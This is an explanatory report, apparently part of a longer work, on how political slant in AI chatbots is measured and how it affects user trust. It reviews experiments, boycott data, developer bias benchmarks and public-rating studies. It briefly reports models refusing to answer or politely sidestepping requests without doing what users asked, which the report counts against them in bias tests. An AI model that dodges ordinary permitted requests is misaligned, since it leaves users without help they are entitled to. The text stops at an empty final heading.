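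Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used each of two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one of the chatbots after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News.

| Headline and the chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
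|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The political distance that participants saw between themselves and the chatbot made little difference to these changes. The one exception was in the first study, where a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust less if the headline suited the other side and the chatbot seemed politically far from the participant. That caution is sensible, since a partisan source has a motive to confirm news that helps its side.

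However, politics mattered a good deal when people could choose their chatbot, with 88.8 percent of liberals picking the left-wing one and 64.2 percent of conservatives picking the right-wing one. People may therefore avoid a chatbot because of its politics and still believe most of what it says when they have to use it.

This result seems to conflict with the 28 percent drop in persuasion, but differences between the experiments could explain why. DiGiuseppe and Robison explicitly warned people about bias before challenging a belief they already held. The experiment by He and colleagues showed people which outlets a chatbot used, then had it give a verdict, with sources, on a headline that many participants had no firm opinion about. It also had no deliberately neutral chatbot for comparison, so both versions may have been less convincing than a neutral one would have been. Finally, it measured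 changes in trust in headlines, which are only indirect evidence of trust in a chatbot.

### One bad answer and many good ones

Suppose Luis has used a chatbot happily for months and then gets one reply that looks plainly hostile to Democrats. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, suggests that he might overreact. In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

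In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, but those people had not first seen the algorithm fail. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people may begin with high expectations of a chatbot and lower them sharply after a visible error.

This carries over to politics only in part, because it concerns visible errors. A forecaster's error becomes obvious when the result comes in, but no later result shows that a reply about abortion was slanted. The people who followed wrong verdicts on headlines probably did so because they didn't recognise them as wrong. If Luis mostly notices slant against his own party, he will lose trust after those answers but not after equally slanted ones that favour it.

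Once someone has noticed a political fault, it may also matter more than a forecasting error, because a hostile reply can suggest that the company is working against its user and not just that the model isn't good enough. This is a guess, since the forecasting experiments involved no suspicion of political motives.

It can be reasonable to give one bad answer more weight than several good ones. Suppose a biased chatbot would insult a politician in 10 percent of its replies to a certain request, and a fair one in only 1 percent. One insult multiplies the odds that the chatbot is biased by ten. Each polite reply multiplies those odds by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 polite replies to cancel the insult. With the milder question in the earlier example, a slanted answer tripled the odds and a fair one halved them, so two fair answers would more than cancel a slanted one. Luis's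 reaction is therefore excessive only if fair chatbots often give replies like the one he saw.

### Leaving ChatGPT over politics

In 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions for political reasons. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, many organisers joined after political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became public. Others objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool that used an OpenAI model.

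The QuitGPT campaign grew after OpenAI agreed on February 28 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reports that the campaign accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety. The campaign recommended Claude, Gemini and several privacy-focused chatbots, and strongly advised against Grok.

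The campaign's own figures are hard to interpret. Organisers first counted 17,000 people who had pledged to cancel or said they already had. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports a much larger claim. By early March, the campaign said more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who had only shared a message on social media.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the analytics company Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in one day. But the number of Americans using the app each day ended up only 2 percent below its level a week earlier. These figures can both be right if few users normally delete the app. For example, if one user in 1,000 deletes it on a normal day, a 295 percent rise means about four in 1,000 did.

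Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on March 2, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes the growth partly to new products and viral marketing. QuitGPT was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and concerned about OpenAI's power.

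Many people also leave chatbots when there is no boycott. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a working paper based on the card payments of 174 million consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year, and switching rose sharply around major model releases. Customers were much less loyal to any one company than to AI in general. A cancellation in March 2026 could have been a protest, a move to a better model, or an attempt to save $20 a month.

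QuitGPT shows that some people will leave a chatbot over politics but are still willing to use AI. It provides little evidence of how people's own tests of a chatbot affect them, because its supporters objected to OpenAI's conduct rather than to slanted answers. A supporter could have found ChatGPT fair on abortion and still deleted it.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured people's trust in a chatbot before and after they tested it with their own political questions. This is the main gap in the evidence on such tests.

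Two studies come close to measuring how a verdict about bias changes trust and use. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people used a chatbot designed to help them compare parties, then rated how truthful it was and whether it favoured some parties. The researchers asked about voting intentions before and after the conversation, but about truthfulness and bias only afterwards. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer, but they weren't trying to find out whether the chatbot was biased. The researchers suggest that people may ask political questions that confirm their existing views and trust the answers that do so. This is plausible when people test a chatbot for bias too, though the study was not designed to examine it.

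Other evidence suggests that a test could raise trust in a chatbot as well as lower it. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed some people who had tested chatbots before deciding to use them, and presumably some chatbots passed. Survey respondents have also shown more interest in using models that researchers had prompted to be neutral.

To find out whether testing a chatbot changes how much people trust and use it, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to test its politics in their own way and others to use it for something unrelated. Comparing people who choose to test chatbots with people who don't would not be enough, because suspicious people are probably more likely to run a test. Researchers could also vary how slanted the chatbot was, to see whether a fair one gains trust and a slanted one loses it. They would need to ask separately about trust in the answers,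 the product and AI in general, and record for several weeks whether people kept using the chatbot and for what. Without the group that ran no test, they couldn't tell whether Dana's three questions had lowered her trust or whether her colleague's remark had already done so.

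## How developers, governments and journalists test for slant

In May 2026, the evaluation company Forum AI reported that when Grok's answers about the news were biased, they mostly favoured the right. A month later, The Washington Post reported that Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. Unlike Dana, each organisation asked several chatbots a fixed set of questions and scored the answers by a fixed rule. Forum AI used more than 3,100 questions (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026), while the Post used a few dozen (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). A fixed procedure makes a result easier to repeat, but the result still depends on what the testers ask and what they count.

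### Questionnaires and forced answers

A common method is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire written for people. The researchers decide beforehand which answers count as left and which as right. For example, they might score each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), then flip the sign for left-wing statements so that negative scores always mean left. A chatbot that agrees the government should regulate corporations more scores −1. If it also strongly disagrees that the rich pay too much tax, it scores −2 on that statement, and its average is −1.5.

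Many questionnaires have two such scales. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that used statements from candidate tests, which are quizzes that match voters with politicians. The researchers placed the statements on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one, and asked leading models to take positions on them. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice.

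A questionnaire of this kind doesn't allow a balanced answer. Suppose a model has a 55 percent chance of picking the left-wing answer to each of 20 statements and a 45 percent chance of picking the right-wing one. If the researchers record only its most likely answer each time, they will get 20 left-wing answers, and the model will look strongly partisan. It might have set out both sides every time if allowed to answer in free text.

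In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered the Political Compass Test differently when they could write freely, and that the answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam argues that the left lean in many studies may therefore come from the questionnaire format. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, one from before post-training and one from after. The earlier version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The later one described the proposal neutrally, and its other continuations were balanced too. But Tam never gave the model a questionnaire, so the study did not test this explanation for the left lean.

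In tests on the 2026 midterms, Convovo's GPT model nearly always picked the Democrat when told to name one candidate, and Bot Mutiny reports that the model agreed with Grok in less than 10 percent of races. But ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone when Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project asked it for voting advice without insisting on a name. The tests used different interfaces and races, so the demand for a name may not explain the whole difference. Still, users who never demand a name will hardly ever see the lean that Convovo found.

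Researchers can avoid forced choices by having models write ordinary texts and then classifying the texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models completed 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues, producing just over 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it addressed and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed clearly on migration, crime and gender.

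The Swedish result doesn't refute the Danish one, because the countries, models and issues differed as well as the format. The political middle also varies by place, so a text on health care that sits between the Swedish parties would probably seem left-wing in Texas.

### What OpenAI's grader scores

OpenAI wrote five test questions on each of about 100 topics, which it took from party platforms and cultural disputes. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in "security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests". The charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

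A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for the five kinds of bias OpenAI defines, such as one-sided coverage and presenting opinions as the model's own. It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI reported in October 2025 that two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and that GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower. The rubric is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

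The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. That asymmetry may be real, but the questions are not paired prompts, so some may be harder to answer calmly than others. The liberal question about the border is about why the country is funding a policy, while the conservative one is about why the country doesn't use its military.

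OpenAI's score measures how much bias an answer contains, not which side it favours, so Dana can't use it to find out whether ChatGPT leans left. OpenAI also left out answers that draw on web search, which slanted sources could affect. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI's post gives only ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

### Anthropic's pairs

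Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. The 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, jokes and direct questions. eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the pairing with one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that the law weakens it.

A Claude model grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, which means that both requests get help of similar depth and quality. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses. In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent.

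Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers. (Anthropic first published 28 percent and corrected it eleven days later.) A model can still do well on even-handedness with a rate this low, because two equally one-sided essays count as an even-handed pair, but a user who asks for only one of them will see no sign of balance.

Claude graded its own responses, so it might have favoured them. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the pairs. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. Both models could still be making the same mistakes, but their high agreement makes simple favouritism towards Claude less likely.

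Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So part of Llama's score depends on whether politely avoiding a request counts as fair, a question Dana's abortion answer also raises.

The conditions weren't equal either. Anthropic ran Claude with its public system prompt, which includes instructions on political even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. The lack of one may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, though Gemini also had none and scored highest.

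In June 2026, Anthropic changed how the test's grader handles answers that appear partly in a separate document, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly. Small differences between scores published at different times may therefore be meaningless. By September, the company was reporting results both with and without the system prompt, which helps separate the effects of training from those of the prompt.

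Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one.

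In October, Anthropic scored its newest models at 99 percent for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tried 36 pairs of mirrored prompts of its own on two of those models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm Anthropic's figure. By the formula for runs of fair answers, a model that passed all 36 could still treat up to 8 percent of pairs unevenly.

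Scores this close to 100 make it hard to tell good models apart. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed in the same sense that it tests, so a high score is good evidence that the training worked but weaker evidence that people with a different idea of fairness would be satisfied.

### Thirty words for The Washington Post

The Post took its questions from Hall and Westwood's survey of ordinary Americans. They include whether to abolish the electoral college, raise taxes on the wealthy and adopt single-payer health care. Schaul sent them to the chatbots through developer interfaces and told the chatbots to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only a left-leaning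 argument.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. All of these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30 questions, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, which is too little to rank one above the other. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

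OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable. An OpenAI model scored the repeats after matching the reporter's judgement in 98 percent of cases. The developer interface is a more likely explanation, because ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't apply there.

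Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. The objection is reasonable, since Hall and Westwood had used almost the same instructions but asked for longer answers. A model limited to 30 words has to leave things out, which makes the format a mild version of a forced choice. But one-sided answers were still avoidable, since Gemini fit in both sides nearly every time.

The scoring rule has its own weakness, because it checks whether an argument is present but not whether it deserves to be included. Gemini even gave arguments on both sides of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. This counts as balance under the rule, though many readers would call it a fault.

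### Congress, the Supreme Court and the electorate

Aldahoul and colleagues compare models with people instead of defining neutrality. They told each model to act as a member of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 survey questions. They then used statistical methods to place models and people on the same scales, with those that gave similar answers close together.

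The models look different on each scale. Compared with 1,327 legislators, they fell mostly between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, although they were liberal on civil rights. Every model was to the left of the moderate conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Compared with 60,000 voters, every model was on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative models were close to the average weak Democrat.

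One reason for the difference is that a survey question about abortion has obvious left and right answers, while the description of a bill or a court case often doesn't. On bills and cases, the models sided with each party about equally often. They may be moderate, or they may be unable to tell which party a bill suits.

The models' lean on the survey also varied by issue. About half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal positions were concentrated in health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.

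The models mostly kept their positions when the researchers dropped the pretending and just asked for "Support" or "Oppose", so the pretending didn't produce these results. Several models refused when asked to answer "as an LLM", but the rest stayed fairly consistent.

### Real questions, mostly neutral answers

Because few people ask a chatbot to vote on 46 policies in one word each, Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five other models. Three more models acted as judges, viewing all six answers to a question without the models' names and labelling each one conservative, neutral or liberal. The table gives the majority label for the 883 questions on which all three judges returned valid verdicts.

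| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Every model's survey answers resembled a Democrat's, but between 64 and 81 percent of the answers to real questions were neutral. Much of this difference must come from the questions. A survey item always requires a position, whereas nearly two thirds of the political messages in Zu's collections were requests for information or an explanation, which a model can often give without taking sides. Models can also qualify their answers to real questions.

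The direction of the lean doesn't change with the method, however. Among the answers that were not neutral, between 60 percent (Grok) and 88 percent (Qwen) were liberal. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean isn't just a product of the survey format, and on this evidence they are right. Tam's argument still matters, because forcing a choice makes the lean look far more common than it is in ordinary use.

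The exact percentages are open to some doubt. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three judges agreed on only 52 to 64 percent of the answers. If the judges lean the same way as the models they judged, they may also have rated mildly liberal answers as neutral.

Grok's results show why a net figure can mislead. Its share of liberal answers exceeded its share of conservative ones by 7 points, almost the same as the original ChatGPT's 6, but only Mistral had a smaller share of neutral answers. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economics, so testers who choose different topics could easily disagree about which way it leans, as Forum AI and the Post did.

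### The effect of post-training

To find out where the lean comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to two versions of three open-weight models, one trained only to predict text and one that had also been through post-training. On the 2022 survey, the post-trained version scored further left than the text-prediction version by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. All three post-trained versions scored near the average strong Democrat, who is at about −3.1 on the same scale. The 2024 survey gave a similar result. The researchers ran each version ten times, reversing the answer options in half of the runs.

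These comparisons are better evidence than the complaint that chatbots simply repeat a liberal internet, because each one starts from the same training text. They don't show which part of post-training was responsible. The companies' guidelines, the people who ranked the answers and the example conversations could all have contributed.

The earlier versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but they weren't necessarily centrist, because a model with no consistent politics also scores near the middle. Post-training made the answers more consistent and more liberal. Tam, however, found that it made open-ended text more balanced. Both findings can be true of the same model if post-training teaches it to present several perspectives when it can, but leaves it with a liberal default when it can present only one.

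### What Washington asks of its suppliers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

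The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

Neither document prescribes a set of questions or a passing score, so the developers' own evaluations are an obvious form of evidence. This also gives civil servants a role much like Dana's, since they are to report individual answers they see at work that seem biased to them.

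The rules cover federal contracts, not the app on Dana's phone, but companies have a reason to keep a large customer happy and may not want to maintain two versions of a chatbot with different politics. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its paired-prompt test as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In June 2026, Schaul reported that the order had raised fears among Democrats that chatbots would start tilting right. Brookings warned that political pressure to make chatbots more conservative would fundamentally undermine trust.

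A company could satisfy an official who reads its documents and still sell a slanted model. It could also fail the review because the official dislikes a fair answer. The ban on deliberate bias is especially hard to enforce with a test, because a model's answers can show bias but not whether anyone intended it.

### Dana's test beside the others

| Test | Coverage | Who can repeat it | Who decides what is fair |
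|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 requests | Anyone, roughly | Dana |
| OpenAI | About 500 questions on 100 topics | OpenAI | OpenAI's rubric, applied by GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | Anyone, with the published prompts | Anthropic's criteria, applied by Claude |
| The Washington Post | About 30 questions | Anyone, with the published code | A reporter |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, survey | 46 questions | Anyone, with the published code | Nobody; they compare models with voters |
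| Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations | 883 real questions | Anyone, with the published code | A majority of three models |

Dana's test covers far less than those run by developers, governments and journalists. She can't tell from three requests whether a model is liberal on health care and conservative on policing. She also didn't record the model version, so neither she nor anyone else could repeat her test properly.

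Her test is more realistic. She used the app she would have used for the ballot measure, including its hidden instructions and filters, whereas the Post and Convovo worked through developer interfaces. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that audits typically ignore what a chatbot has learned from a user's earlier conversations, although the answer can depend on who is asking. Anthropic's test stops after one reply, so it can't detect a model that stays neutral until the user presses it. Aldahoul and colleagues used real questions from strangers, but this solves only part of the problem because the models answer them without the rest of the conversation.

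The formal tests have an advantage in fairness because their rules are set before the answers arrive, whereas Dana decided what a fair poem looked like after reading two of them. But people still have to choose those rules. The Post would mark down an answer that gives only the left's case against the death penalty, while Anthropic would accept it if the user had asked for that case and the model would argue the opposite equally well. None of the tests in the table uses a cross-section of readers to judge whether an answer seems slanted.

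Dana could combine her own test with theirs. She could take five of Anthropic's published pairs on taxes or schools, decide what would count as unequal treatment, and then put each request to her own app in a new chat.

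## Asking people to rate the slant of answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge chatbot answers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and The Washington Post each used a model or a reporter. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), 10,007 Americans judged answers from 24 models, making 18 judgements each and 180,126 in total.

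### What the raters saw

The study covered 30 political topics, including school vouchers, gun control, tariffs and birthright citizenship. Hall thought political quizzes were a poor imitation of how people use chatbots, so the researchers looked for questions a user might ask. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of those questions. The researchers avoided leading questions because they first wanted to know how models handle a topic when the user gives no hint of a view.

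Schaul reports that the models had to write at a ninth-grade level and avoid the first person. A model therefore couldn't write "I think" or "As an AI, I have no opinion". These rules make the answers easier to compare but less like the replies Dana got.

Raters saw two answers side by side without the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, according to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Since raters didn't know which answer came from Grok, their opinion of Elon Musk couldn't affect the rating.

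Raters placed one answer on the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, well to the left. The answer supported abolition on the grounds that it "promotes fairness", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters scored an answer from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly far to the right.

### A lean that both parties saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Harrison reports that Democrats also saw a left lean in the answers from seven of the eight companies' models. If the hostile media effect fully explained these ratings, Democrats should have seen the answers as right-leaning.

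OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so the Democrats' seven companies must include at least one with a very small overall lean.

Fox Business gives the scores of two models, with negative numbers for a slant toward Democrats.

| Model | Average slant | Topics slanted left | Topics with no slant | Topics slanted right |
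|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

Gemini's answers on most topics showed no slant either way, so its low average is unlikely to come from averaging opposite slants like those Aldahoul and colleagues found.

The size of an average score is harder to interpret. If a judgement of left slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and right slant as +1, an average of −0.17 means that left judgements outnumbered right ones by 17 in every 100. That could be 30 left and 13 right, or 55 left and 38 right, so the average doesn't show how many readers noticed any slant.

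In the later wave, from late summer 2025, Grok replaced OpenAI's model as the one people rated most left-slanted. *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats in every major model, while Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five. The new ranking may not mean that Grok had changed, because the first ranking pooled all of a company's models, the later one compared individual models, and the companies had released new models in between.

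### From paired judgements to a scale

Comparing two answers is usually easier than giving one answer a score, but it produces a list of winners rather than a scale. The standard way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives every answer a score, s. The probability that a rater judges answer i to be further left than answer j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50 percent chance of being judged further left. If their scores differ by 0.8, the higher-scoring answer's chance is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 69 percent. Researchers use a computer to find the scores that make the raters' judgements most probable.

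The formula also predicts how raters would judge pairs of answers that nobody has compared. Suppose 69 percent of raters judge X to be further left than Y, and 69 percent judge Y to be further left than Z. X and Z then differ by 1.6, and the formula predicts that 83 percent of raters would judge X to be further left than Z.

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If all 24 models leaned left, one of them would still be placed furthest right, and the scores would not show that it leaned left too.

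Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used a simpler estimator, the average of the raters' evaluations, as *AI's Political Architecture* explains. Raters could say that neither answer was biased, and gave a direction when they did see bias, so zero on this scale means they saw no net slant. But the average also depends on which answers are paired together. A mildly slanted answer looks worse beside a careful one than beside a heavily slanted one, so each model has to appear in many different pairs.

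### Telling models to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Raters saw less slant in them, especially Republicans, who had seen the most in the original answers. They also trusted the answers more and were more willing to consider using the model. With the instruction, a Google model asked about the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

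The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. Raters may have responded partly to this cautious tone, which a model can adopt without changing which arguments it uses.

An experiment with news headlines suggests that softening the tone is not enough to improve how readers rate a text from the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) asked 179 Republicans to read ten opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. Some headlines were unchanged, and in others a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words had no effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on readers' willingness to consider the view. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures. Liberals did not rate the reframed headlines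 lower.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

An answer can avoid slant by saying nothing useful. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore define neutrality by what people on each side of an issue approve of. Their definition works in four steps:

1. Divide people by their position on the issue.
2. Measure how much each side approves of every available answer.
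3. Discard an answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
4. From these, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

They call the result maximum equal approval. The idea comes partly from conflict mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. On this view, one source that both sides trust is better than a separate trusted source for each side.

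To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues, took ten questions on each from Reddit, and lightly edited them. The questions ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one paragraph of equal length. This produced 1,600 answers.

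The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows average approval from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column gives the number of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
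|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Answers from four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's answers pleased both sides about equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer pleased both sides at least as much and one side more. Grok's balance was also only an average across issues, since its answers on abortion appealed more to liberals and its answers on deportation appealed more to conservatives.

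On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is mild approval, since 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". Models also did worse on politically charged questions, which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall could not have found because they asked plain ones.

Grouping participants by their views on each issue, rather than by party, puts a Republican who likes unions with other union supporters when the question is about unions. This is an advantage because participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with their position on a general left–right scale.

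Participants gave 29,736 ratings, but that is only about 19 for each of the 1,600 answers, with perhaps nine from each side. This is enough to compare kinds of answer but too few to tell whether a particular answer is neutral. Even for one kind of answer on one issue, there were only about 93 ratings from each side. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average has a margin of error of about 0.06, and some of the wins in the table could easily have gone to another model.

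The participants were Americans paid to take the survey through the website Prolific. Most were women, and they were younger on average than the US population. They judged questions written by other people and answers of at most about 150 words. The researchers assumed that each issue has two main sides, which won't always be true elsewhere.

### Do people prefer neutral answers?

Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above slanted ones, even when the slant favoured their own party. Stray and colleagues found that people on each side most approved of the answer that argued for their own position. Their approval of the balanced answer was lower by less than 10 percent on average, but by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion. One participant who opposed school vouchers objected to the balanced answer about them because "There are not two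 sides of this coin".

The studies asked different questions and also differed in who decided whether an answer was slanted. Hall grouped answers by how slanted the raters said they were. Readers who agree with an answer may both rate it highly and see no slant in it, which would make unslanted answers look popular. Stray and colleagues told the model which side to take, so their result is better evidence of whether people prefer balance. It suggests that people accept balanced answers with slightly less satisfaction rather than prefer them.

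Participants also rated a one-sided answer that favoured their side and a balanced answer as almost equally fair, with a difference of at most 2 percent on average. Dana may therefore be unable to tell whether an answer is balanced or on her side by judging how fair it seems. Researchers need raters from both sides even if every rater is trying to be fair.

### Three answers and three winners

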